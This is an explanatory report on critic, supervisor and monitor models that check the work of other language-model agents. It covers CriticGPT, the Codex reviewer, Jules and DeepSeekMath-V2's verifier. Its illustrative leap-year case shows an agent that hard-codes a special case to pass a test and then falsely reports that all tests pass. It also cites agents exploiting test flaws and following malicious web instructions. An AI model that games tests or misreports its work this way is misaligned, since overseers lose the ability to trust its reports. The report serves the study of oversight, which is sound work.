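# Critic and Supervisor Agents That Check the Work of Other Language-Model Agents

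## What critics and supervisors of AI agents do, and what they are shown

A language-model agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own. It runs programs, opens files or web pages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Many agents now run alongside a second model that checks their work. The second model may grade a finished answer, review a code change before a programmer accepts it, or hold a command until it has judged the command safe. Developers use these pairings for mathematical proofs, software and web research. Anthropic offers an automatic approver with its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI offers one with Codex.

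Names for the second model vary between papers. In this report, the *primary agent* does the task. A *critic* judges the primary agent's work and says what is wrong with it. A *supervisor*, or meta-agent, watches the primary agent work and can change what happens next. A *monitor* looks for errors or misconduct and raises an alert, whether or not it can intervene. A *checker* is any critic, supervisor or monitor, and one system can fill more than one of these roles.

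### One task, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a program has a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function accepts years divisible by 4 unless they are also divisible by 100. It omits the exception that years divisible by 400 are leap years, so it gives the wrong answer for 2000. One of the project's 212 tests fails for this reason, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing test.

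The agent opens the test and the function. It writes in its reasoning that the correct rule involves 400, that changing the general rule might break other parts of the program, and that an exception for the year 2000 will be enough to pass the test. It adds the exception, runs that single test, sees it pass, and reports that it has fixed the leap-year handling and that all tests pass. The full record of the run, from the instructions to the final report, is its *trajectory*. Designers can choose how much of it to show a checker.

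At a minimum, a critic sees the final output, which in this example is the changed code and the report. In *output-only checking*, it sees nothing else. Such a critic might well notice that the agent has hard-coded the year 2000, and ask what happens in 2400. But it cannot tell that the claim about the tests is unfounded unless it can run the tests itself.

A supervisor that also sees the agent's actions and their results can easily spot the false claim. Each command that an agent issues to act on the world is a *tool call*, and the log of tool calls contains one test run where the report implies 212. Checking these calls, known as *action monitoring*, can also reveal actions that left no mark on the finished code, such as deleting a file. The log doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. An agent that didn't know the 400-year rule and an agent that knew it but took a shortcut could leave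 identical logs.

The shortcut is stated plainly in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A checker that reads this text is doing *reasoning monitoring*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives a structural reason to expect the text to be useful. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers of the network to later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. This doesn't guarantee that a checker will see a problem, because some of the relevant reasoning may be short enough to stay inside the network, and the written part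 may look harmless.

A critic can also be shown an agent's *internal activations*, the numbers a network computes as it produces each word. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. A probe trained to detect when a model is stating something false might flag an untrue "all tests pass" even if the written reasoning never mentioned the tests. Probes need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models normally lack. Word probabilities are a simpler internal signal. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a search agent's probabilities spread over possible next words and compares this with how far the retrieved documents disagree. If the agent is very confident despite conflicting evidence, or very uncertain despite clear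 evidence, this triggers a slower monitor that uses more computation.

Researchers use *monitorability* to mean how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. It depends on the model, the task and the observer, so two checkers may differ in how much they can tell from the same trajectory.

### What a checker may do, and when

A checker has the least power when it only scores the work. It might give the leap-year patch three out of ten, and another part of the system then decides whether to discard the patch and try again. Checkers can score the end result (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision). A checker that comments goes further and explains that the code will fail in 2400, but leaves the decision to someone else. One that advises adds its remarks to the primary agent's context while that agent is still working, for instance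 telling it to run the whole test suite before reporting.

A supervisor can also block an action, which the agent cannot simply ignore. For example, it might refuse to let the agent upload the patch. A checker can also take over and write the correct rule itself. One system can have several of these powers. Korbak and colleagues suggest that after a monitor flags a response, the system could block it, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

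A check's timing limits what it can do. Only a check before an action can prevent it, but the checker has to judge the action without knowing its result, and the agent has to wait. Checks during a run, between steps or at signs of trouble, can keep an agent from building on an early mistake, though they can also disrupt work that was going well. After the run, the checker can examine the whole trajectory without time pressure. It can still keep a bad patch out of the product, but it cannot recall an email or restore a file that has no backup.

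### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can miss a real problem or flag a harmless case. *Recall* is the share of real problems it catches, and the *false-negative rate* is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that point to real problems.

Precision is usually what a person on the receiving end of the alarms cares about, and it depends on something outside the checker, namely how common real problems are. Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of all cases that are really bad. Correct flags then make up r × p of all cases and false alarms make up f × (1 − p), so

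precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

A checker's precision depends on how common bad calls are. If 100 of 10,000 tool calls are bad, a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags 495 harmless ones, so its precision is 15%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 calls are bad, the same checker's precision is 82%. When 1% of calls are bad, its false-positive rate must be below about 0.9% for most of its alarms to be real.

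A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether 1,000 reasoning steps were sound, with 79.0% accuracy. It caught 21.4% of the unsound steps and raised 144 false alarms. Those figures imply that 84 steps were unsound, that it caught 18 of them, and that its precision was 11%. After one round of correction to its prompt, accuracy rose to 85.7% and false alarms fell to 76, but the share of unsound steps it caught fell to 20.2%. Approving every step would have been 91.6% accurate, higher than either version. The paper's baselines tuned for accuracy alone found no unsound steps.

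How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the checker can do. If an alarm wakes an engineer at night, a 5% false-alarm rate is intolerable. If it only makes the agent propose a different command, even a monitor with a high false-positive rate can be useful, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

### Why not let the agent check itself?

The primary agent can be asked to check its own work, which avoids the need for a second model. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it, repeating the feedback and revision up to four times. Across seven tasks the average gain was about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies, for example, rose from 25.4 to 74.6. In mathematics the method gained at most 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's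 feedback on mathematical answers was that everything looked good, and the researchers note that a chain of reasoning that only looks consistent can mislead the model reading it.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory of past attempts. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short note on what went wrong, which the actor reads before its next try. The system completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over a series of trials, and it scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems where GPT-4 had scored 80%. However, the evaluation often relied on more than the model's own judgment. For the household tasks, the evaluator could be a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating itself or took more than 30 actions. In a question-answering test, the system was told after each attempt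 whether its answer was correct.

The dispute came to centre on this last kind of help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguished self-correction that uses outside feedback from what they named *intrinsic self-correction*, where the model has only the question and its own earlier answer. They first repeated the earlier set-up, which used the correct answer to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. But that procedure retries only the wrong answers, so accuracy cannot fall, and even random guessing on the retries would raise it.

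The gain disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. On the same questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics after two rounds. Rewording the review prompt did not restore the gain. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its first answer, and when it did change one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also retested one of the Self-Refine tasks, which was to write sentences containing a long list of required concepts. When the first prompt stated the requirement fully, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

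GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current reasoning models have been trained in long chains of thought, in which they often go back over their own steps. They sometimes correct errors in the process. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models, even those without special training in reasoning, could recover from errors the experimenters had inserted into their reasoning. But self-correction is unreliable. In *AhaPro* (2026), a test on visual word puzzles, two recent Qwen models from Alibaba both settled on a wrong first candidate in 68 puzzles. Qwen 3.7 Plus later corrected 4 of them, and Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 10.

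For a separate second pass, the result of 2023 needs amending. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared eleven correction methods and found real gains for ordinary models, with only marginal ones for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model. They also measured the two rates that decide the matter. Using a method in which the model puts verification questions to itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. Some arithmetic shows why good models get less out of this. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the repair rate and m the spoiling rate, the net change in accuracy is

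(1 − a) × c − a × m

which is positive only while a is below c / (c + m). With these rates the break-even point is about 84%. A model that starts at 70% gains 7 points and one that starts at 95% loses 5. (A stronger model would of course have rates of its own, so the exact threshold does not carry over.)

Whether models improve their answers by reviewing them depends as much on the task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most consistent gains on logic problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. On these problems, Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. On a set of harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026)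 compares people and models using the same two-pass procedure. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83% to 88% on average, while for four of the five models the results of reviewing an answer did not differ statistically from those of asking the question again. All five models got worse at rating film reviews. Further runs with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on 248 decisions from real research projects. For each decision, the model chooses between a plan proposed by an AI agent and the plan that resulted from a senior researcher's correction. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, answered and then reviewed their answers twice with no feedback. The first review fixed 422 errors and introduced 302, while the second fixed 264 and introduced 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2%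 to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept cases on which model answers varied, so the low scores are weak evidence about research decisions in general, but the finding that repeated review can introduce errors as well as fix them is hard to dismiss.

Models can now correct themselves, and they do so effectively on problems with easily checked answers, so the title of the 2023 paper is no longer accurate. Its narrower finding still holds, even for current reasoning models. A model that reviews its own answer without new information does not reliably correct it.

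A separate checker can contribute something the first agent lacks, but using a second model doesn't guarantee this. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two coding models reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without being able to run the code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% alone and the same share after reviewing itself, because it repaired three solutions and broke three others. Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 71.6% to 84.5% by reviewing itself, and to 89.7% with Claude as its reviewer. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more here than whether it was a different model, and two different models can still miss the same errors.

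Ability is only one reason to use a separate checker. Developers can also train a model specifically to criticise. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers this approach alongside scoring models that locate the faulty step and send the writer back to it. Developers can give the checker different evidence from the agent's, or start it fresh, without the assumptions the agent has built up over hours of work. They can also keep the authority to approve commands separate from the agent doing the work, because an agent that approves its own commands has no independent check on them, however good its judgement.

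### How much should the checker see?

Someone has to decide which of the four kinds of evidence the separate checker gets, and here two sensible intuitions pull in opposite directions.

On one view, showing a checker more of an agent's process gives it more clues, and withholding the reasoning discards the best evidence available. The leap-year agent's shortcut is far easier to find in its reasoning than in its code. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in a test or follow a malicious instruction from a web page often say so outright in their chains of thought, for example by writing "Let's hack".

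On the other view, showing a checker more of the agent's process gives the agent more chances to persuade it. The leap-year agent's reasoning contains the admission, but also an excuse (a general change might upset other parts of the program), and a checker that reads the excuse may accept it, even if the agent did not intend to deceive. In the study by Sun and colleagues, models averaged 39.2% when they could see the project's files and notes and 55.8% when they saw only the two plans. In one project, a small language model had scored zero on a group of coding tasks, and the agent had written in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring. Claude Opus 5 took this as fact and backed the agent's plan to switch to a larger model. The claim was wrong, because the scoring program had never extracted the answers it was meant to grade.

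That comparison is inconclusive. The selection of cases affects the result, a long record can lower a model's accuracy through length alone, and 55.8% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison also doesn't separate the agent's explanations from its actions and results, since the project files contained all of them. A fair test would keep the agent and the task the same and vary only what the checker reads.

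## Critics that review finished code: from CriticGPT to the Codex reviewer

CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI research model, did the simplest form of output-only checking. It received a programming question and ChatGPT's code for it, but could not run anything. Its critique was a series of comments, each referring to a quoted piece of the code.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, to address a weakness in how OpenAI trained its chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If raters miss a bug, training rewards the model for it. Raters miss more bugs as answers get harder to judge, so the team trained a critic to help them.

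### Training a critic on planted bugs

To get code with known faults, the team had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, a step the researchers called tampering. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. The team did not strictly enforce this requirement, but the check still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

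The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one compiled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The team trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings, and then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

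ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes unaided, but planted bugs made better training data because they gave the contractors who compared critiques something definite to look for. With unaltered code, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, since they could not easily tell whether an obscure complaint was right. In automated evaluations, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

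The team compared CriticGPT with human contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Unlike CriticGPT, they could run the code, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model-written ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, CriticGPT's critiques were preferred 63% of the time.

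The lower figure is the better guide to everyday use, but it is also biased, because people had already found every natural bug in the test. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor performance mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also acknowledge that some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to hired reviewers of ordinary skill.

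The critic was also useful outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first marked flawless. The two groups of answers aren't quite comparable, since the critic selected the first group, but finding bad answers is a large part of a critic's job.

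### Bugs found and bugs invented

One test question asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder named /safedir. The model's answer checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. This is a real security hole, because the function would open files in a folder named /safedir-old, for example. In the same critique, CriticGPT objected that the function opened files only for reading, though the task had not asked for anything else. When it reviewed another answer, a pair of functions to encrypt and decrypt text, it reported at least one bug that did not exist.

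A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than human reviewers did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate high. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Together, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

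The researchers also built a dial for the trade-off. Their search procedure makes the critic keep adding comments, produces 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of comments

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more real problems but also report more that don't exist. Nobody knew which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. To find out, the team would have had to collect ratings and train a model again for each setting, and it lacked the resources to do so.

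### What a diff leaves out

CriticGPT's test snippets were short and self-contained, but professional programmers mostly change a few lines of a large existing program. They submit the change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues review before it is added to the shared code. The reviewers see the change as a *diff*, a list of the lines removed and added.

By late 2025 OpenAI had a critic for this kind of work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained it as part of two of the company's coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Programmers can have it review pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, or run it on their own machines before they submit anything. (Codex Auto-review, which judges commands that an agent wants to run outside its sandbox, is a different product.)

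Most earlier automated reviewers read only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but a diff can look fine and still break something. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from Codex's own code, where one component sends a notification named rawResponseItem/completed. If someone renamed it rawResponseItem/done, the diff would be one line and the program would compile, but Codex Cloud listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

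A reviewer with access to a project's whole repository can search for other code that depends on a changed line. If it can also run programs, it can test a suspicion before reporting it. In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 with only the diff found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model repository access and the ability to run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved it again.

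CriticGPT's adjustable setting could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both at once is much more valuable. But the experiment doesn't test reading more files and running the code separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

Even the full repository may not contain the information a reviewer needs. The software that listens for a notification may be in another project, and perhaps only a few engineers remember why the name has to stay the same. OpenAI's remedy is a text file, AGENTS.md, where a team writes down rules like this for the reviewer to apply. In July 2026 Srikanth reported that with such rules, the reviewer found 98% of the intended problems in a test suite, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. This mostly shows that the reviewer can follow written instructions, because the problems were violations of rules someone had already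 written. The suite also included safe changes that should have drawn no comment. Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for these but warns that broad rules easily create noise.

### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision on purpose. Programmers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and then it protects nobody. They want the reviewer to post the findings that maximise

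P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids. C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, whether or not it is right. C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong comment, such as lost trust in the reviewer.

Here is the formula with invented numbers. Suppose that a bug, if real, would cost the team 60 minutes later, that checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct is worth

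0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 minutes

and the reviewer should post it. At a 30% chance the value is −2.5 minutes and it should stay silent. The break-even point is one in three. If the same bug would cost 600 minutes, the break-even point drops to about 4%, so a reviewer should be willing to raise quite speculative worries about lost data or security holes. At the other extreme, a typo in a private notebook may not be worth mentioning even when the reviewer is certain, because reading the comment costs more than the typo does.

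Following this logic, the Codex reviewer on GitHub by default posts only problems graded P0 or P1, the most urgent grades, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A team that wants typos in its documentation flagged can add a rule that grades them P1. The reviewer comments but leaves the decision to people, and tests and required human approvals still block changes.

### Why the training checker is a different one

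OpenAI also uses automatic checks to train the models that write code, with the results serving as rewards. False alarms count for less in the formula here because no programmer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let a training checker be over-sensitive as long as it catches as many errors as possible. The checker can also have extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions exactly. By contrast, a reviewer of real pull requests has to infer the author's intent, often from an incomplete description, and annoys people if it insists on a wrong guess.

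Using the same checker to train a coding model and to review code for people could undermine both tasks. A model that trains hard against a checker learns whatever the checker rewards, including its quirks. If the checker penalises unusual but correct code, the model may become overcautious or adopt a stilted style that frustrates users. OpenAI therefore treats the reviewer for people as a separate training task and monitors how well it grades Codex's own output.

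CriticGPT fell somewhere between these two uses. Human raters read its comments, and their ratings were then used to train a model, so both the raters' patience and the accuracy of the reward mattered. That may be part of why its developers could not say how to balance catching more bugs against reporting false ones.

### What the deployment figures measure

In October 2025 the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and it also reviewed every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive. Srikanth gives no newer count of reviews, but reports that OpenAI's own weekly pull requests more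 than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026.

The share of comments that lead to a change is a rough proxy for precision. It understates precision if code authors agree with a comment but have no time to act on it, and overstates it if they accept wrong suggestions because accepting is easier than arguing. The latter is a real possibility because Codex often makes the change for them. The figures don't measure recall, since a bug that the reviewer missed leaves no comment to count. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which would bear on recall, but they give no number. They also worry that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

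### Is checking cheaper than writing?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a reviewer doesn't have to work as hard as the writer, which would roughly double the computation needed for every change. Writing a correct change can take a broad search through possible solutions, while refuting a bad one usually takes a good guess about where it fails and a quick check. For example, an agent needs the whole rule to write the leap-year function correctly, but a reviewer only needs to try 2400 to refute the version that makes a special case of the year 2000.

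The asymmetry is weaker for approval. A reviewer needs only one counterexample to reject a change, but to approve it, the reviewer must judge that none exist. A reviewer that stops early can't tell a sound change from one it hasn't examined properly.

To measure the gap, the team collected an earlier review model's comments on OpenAI's code that people had confirmed as correct. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the code under different limits on computation and counted how many of the known problems it found. It found a large share of the serious ones using a small fraction of the tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) that had been used to write the code. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms.

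The test set contained only bugs that an earlier model had found and a person had confirmed. It left out bugs that both had missed, which are presumably harder to find, so the reviewer's measured recall is probably too high. The test also didn't count any new bugs the reviewer might find with a larger budget, so extra computation may be more useful than the results suggest. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer needs little computation to find the kinds of bug that reviewers already find.

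McAleese and colleagues had already found a case where checking with little compute failed. For a set of hard competition problems, they sampled ChatGPT's answers many times to get one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running the code. Critiques from the model gave them no significant help. The researchers suspected this was because they had spent many attempts on finding the solutions but only one on each critique. A critic that could run the code might have done better. Still, the result suggests that a checker needs more compute for harder problems, even if it needs less than the writer.

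The budget a reviewer needs also seems to depend on who wrote the code. In the OpenAI experiment, the reviewer consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank.

### When writer and reviewer are the same model

This last finding is worrying because the Codex writer and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. If the writer's code relies on a false assumption about how a library behaves, a reviewer that shares the assumption will judge the code correct.

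Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how often models share mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree won't do, because two good models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

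Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same ability would reach. If a and b are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has m options, then

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (m − 1)

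The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions and give the same answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is about 65% and their CAPA is about 0.42. They share many more mistakes than their accuracy alone would explain.

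Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Without an answer key, the judges marked each written answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. The true accuracies and the CAPA scores came from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was legitimate, since more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine. For instance, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

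Choosing a checker from another company may not solve this. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even when the models compared came from different developers. In a separate experiment relevant to using checkers in training, stronger models trained on weaker models' answers gained more on tasks where the two models differed more.

These are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models now much less capable than today's best, and Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation. Their judges could also rely only on their existing knowledge. The Codex reviewer can run the program, and whether it crashes doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgment. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the reviewer still has to choose what to run. A model that overlooked the year 2400 when writing the function may also fail to test it in review.

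Trębacz and colleagues concede that they have no clean, direct way to measure the problem. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful points on pull requests written by Codex and by humans, and conclude that it remains similarly effective on both. They also watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks.

This reply is weak because the 46% and 53%, though fairly close, are shares of the comments that the reviewer made. A bug that both the writer and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so the shares could stay level even if the two missed more of the same bugs. The lower recall on Codex's code in the budget experiment fits the objection better, though the bugs that remain in Codex's code may be subtler or of a different kind. The test by Xiang and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because Codex improved its solutions by reviewing them, although it improved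 them more with Claude as the reviewer.

A better test could plant bugs in code written by Codex, as was done for CriticGPT, or use bugs found only after release. Researchers could then compare how well the Codex reviewer and an equally able reviewer from another developer catch them. Trębacz and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Google's Jules critic

In August 2025, Google's coding agent Jules gained a critic that reviewed code before the user saw it. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the first version as a single pass over the finished patch and its description. The critic flagged problems for Jules to fix and could then review the revised patch, repeating this until it had no more objections. A false alarm wastes computing time instead of annoying a programmer, though it could also lead Jules to spoil a good patch.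 The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

Google soon added to the critic's single final pass. A September update, described in *Improved Jules Critic* (2025), gave the critic more context and let users watch its evaluation step by step. By November the critic also ran again after Jules changed its plan, as Korevec reported in *Building with Gemini 3 in Jules* (2025). In January 2026 Google added a second critic to review plans that would go ahead without a person's approval, before Jules ran any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, but doesn't say what counted as a failure or how many tasks had failed before. If the reduction is relative, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%.

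In October 2026 Google announced that it would close Jules and fold it into Antigravity, its larger platform for coding agents, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Antigravity can split a large job among several parallel agents, and it pairs them with verifier agents that run tests and challenge the diffs, as Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* describes. Unlike the first Jules critic, these verifiers can run the code they check, but Google gives no figure for how many errors they catch.

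## A critic that is itself checked: DeepSeekMath-V2's proof verifier

CriticGPT reported bugs that did not exist, and the setting its developers built to reduce these false reports also made it miss more real bugs. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried a different remedy in mathematics by training a model to check the critic's complaints. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier that looks for faults in them, and a *meta-verifier* that looks for faults in the verifier's criticism.

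The verifier receives the problem, the finished proof and a marking scheme, but not the reasoning that led the model to the proof. This is output-only checking, but a proof contains much more of the relevant evidence than the leap-year patch did. Its steps are written out, and a reader can judge whether each one follows from the one before without knowing how the model thought of it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

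A training system that only compares final answers with a key will fully reward a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Developers have largely trained mathematical models this way, and it was enough for the leading ones to score nearly full marks in competitions that ask for a final answer. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and declare them valid. The method also can't be used when the task is to prove a theorem, because there is no final answer to compare.

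Uesato and colleagues made an earlier comparison of outcome supervision and process supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They counted wrong final answers separately from mistakes in the reasoning. Feedback on outcomes was enough to get the answers right, and it needed fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right took feedback on the steps, or an approximation of that feedback. Their rule of thumb was to score outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and steps otherwise.

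In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps of model-written solutions, then used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step (*Let's Verify Step by Step*). It was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained on final answers. A later paper on deep search by Sun and colleagues lists noisy labels, biased rewards and poor transfer to other kinds of task as weaknesses of such models. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can locate the step where a solution goes wrong.

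### Teaching a verifier to mark proofs

DeepSeek's verifier reads the steps, but at first its training rewarded only its overall verdict. The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts marked a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. A proof that cited a published theorem without proving it could not get full marks.

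The verifier learned to write an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score. Its reward was

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists, so a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if the fault it names doesn't exist. This is the same problem as in the 16/64 example, except that now the verifier gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

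### Checking the criticism

To close this gap, experts also marked a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained the meta-verifier to reproduce their marks. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. If every alleged fault is unfounded it rates the analysis 0, and if only some are, 0.5. It gives 1 when all the alleged faults hold up, the wording is accurate and the score fits them. This rating, R_meta, then entered the verifier's own reward:

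R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

In an invented example, the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The proof factors the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Among these three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the proof concludes that their product is divisible by 6. It doesn't explain that this last step works because 2 and 3 have no common factor other than 1. (This condition matters, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by their product, 24.) Suppose a strict expert gives the proof a score of 0.5 because of this omission.

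The verifier also gives it 0.5, but objects that the claim fails at n = 1, where the expression equals 0. The objection is false, because 0 is 6 × 0. Under the original reward the verifier would have earned 1. Under the new one it earns nothing, and other analyses of the same proof would fare as follows:

| Faults the verifier lists | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false objection about n = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
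| The false objection and the omitted step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The omitted step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
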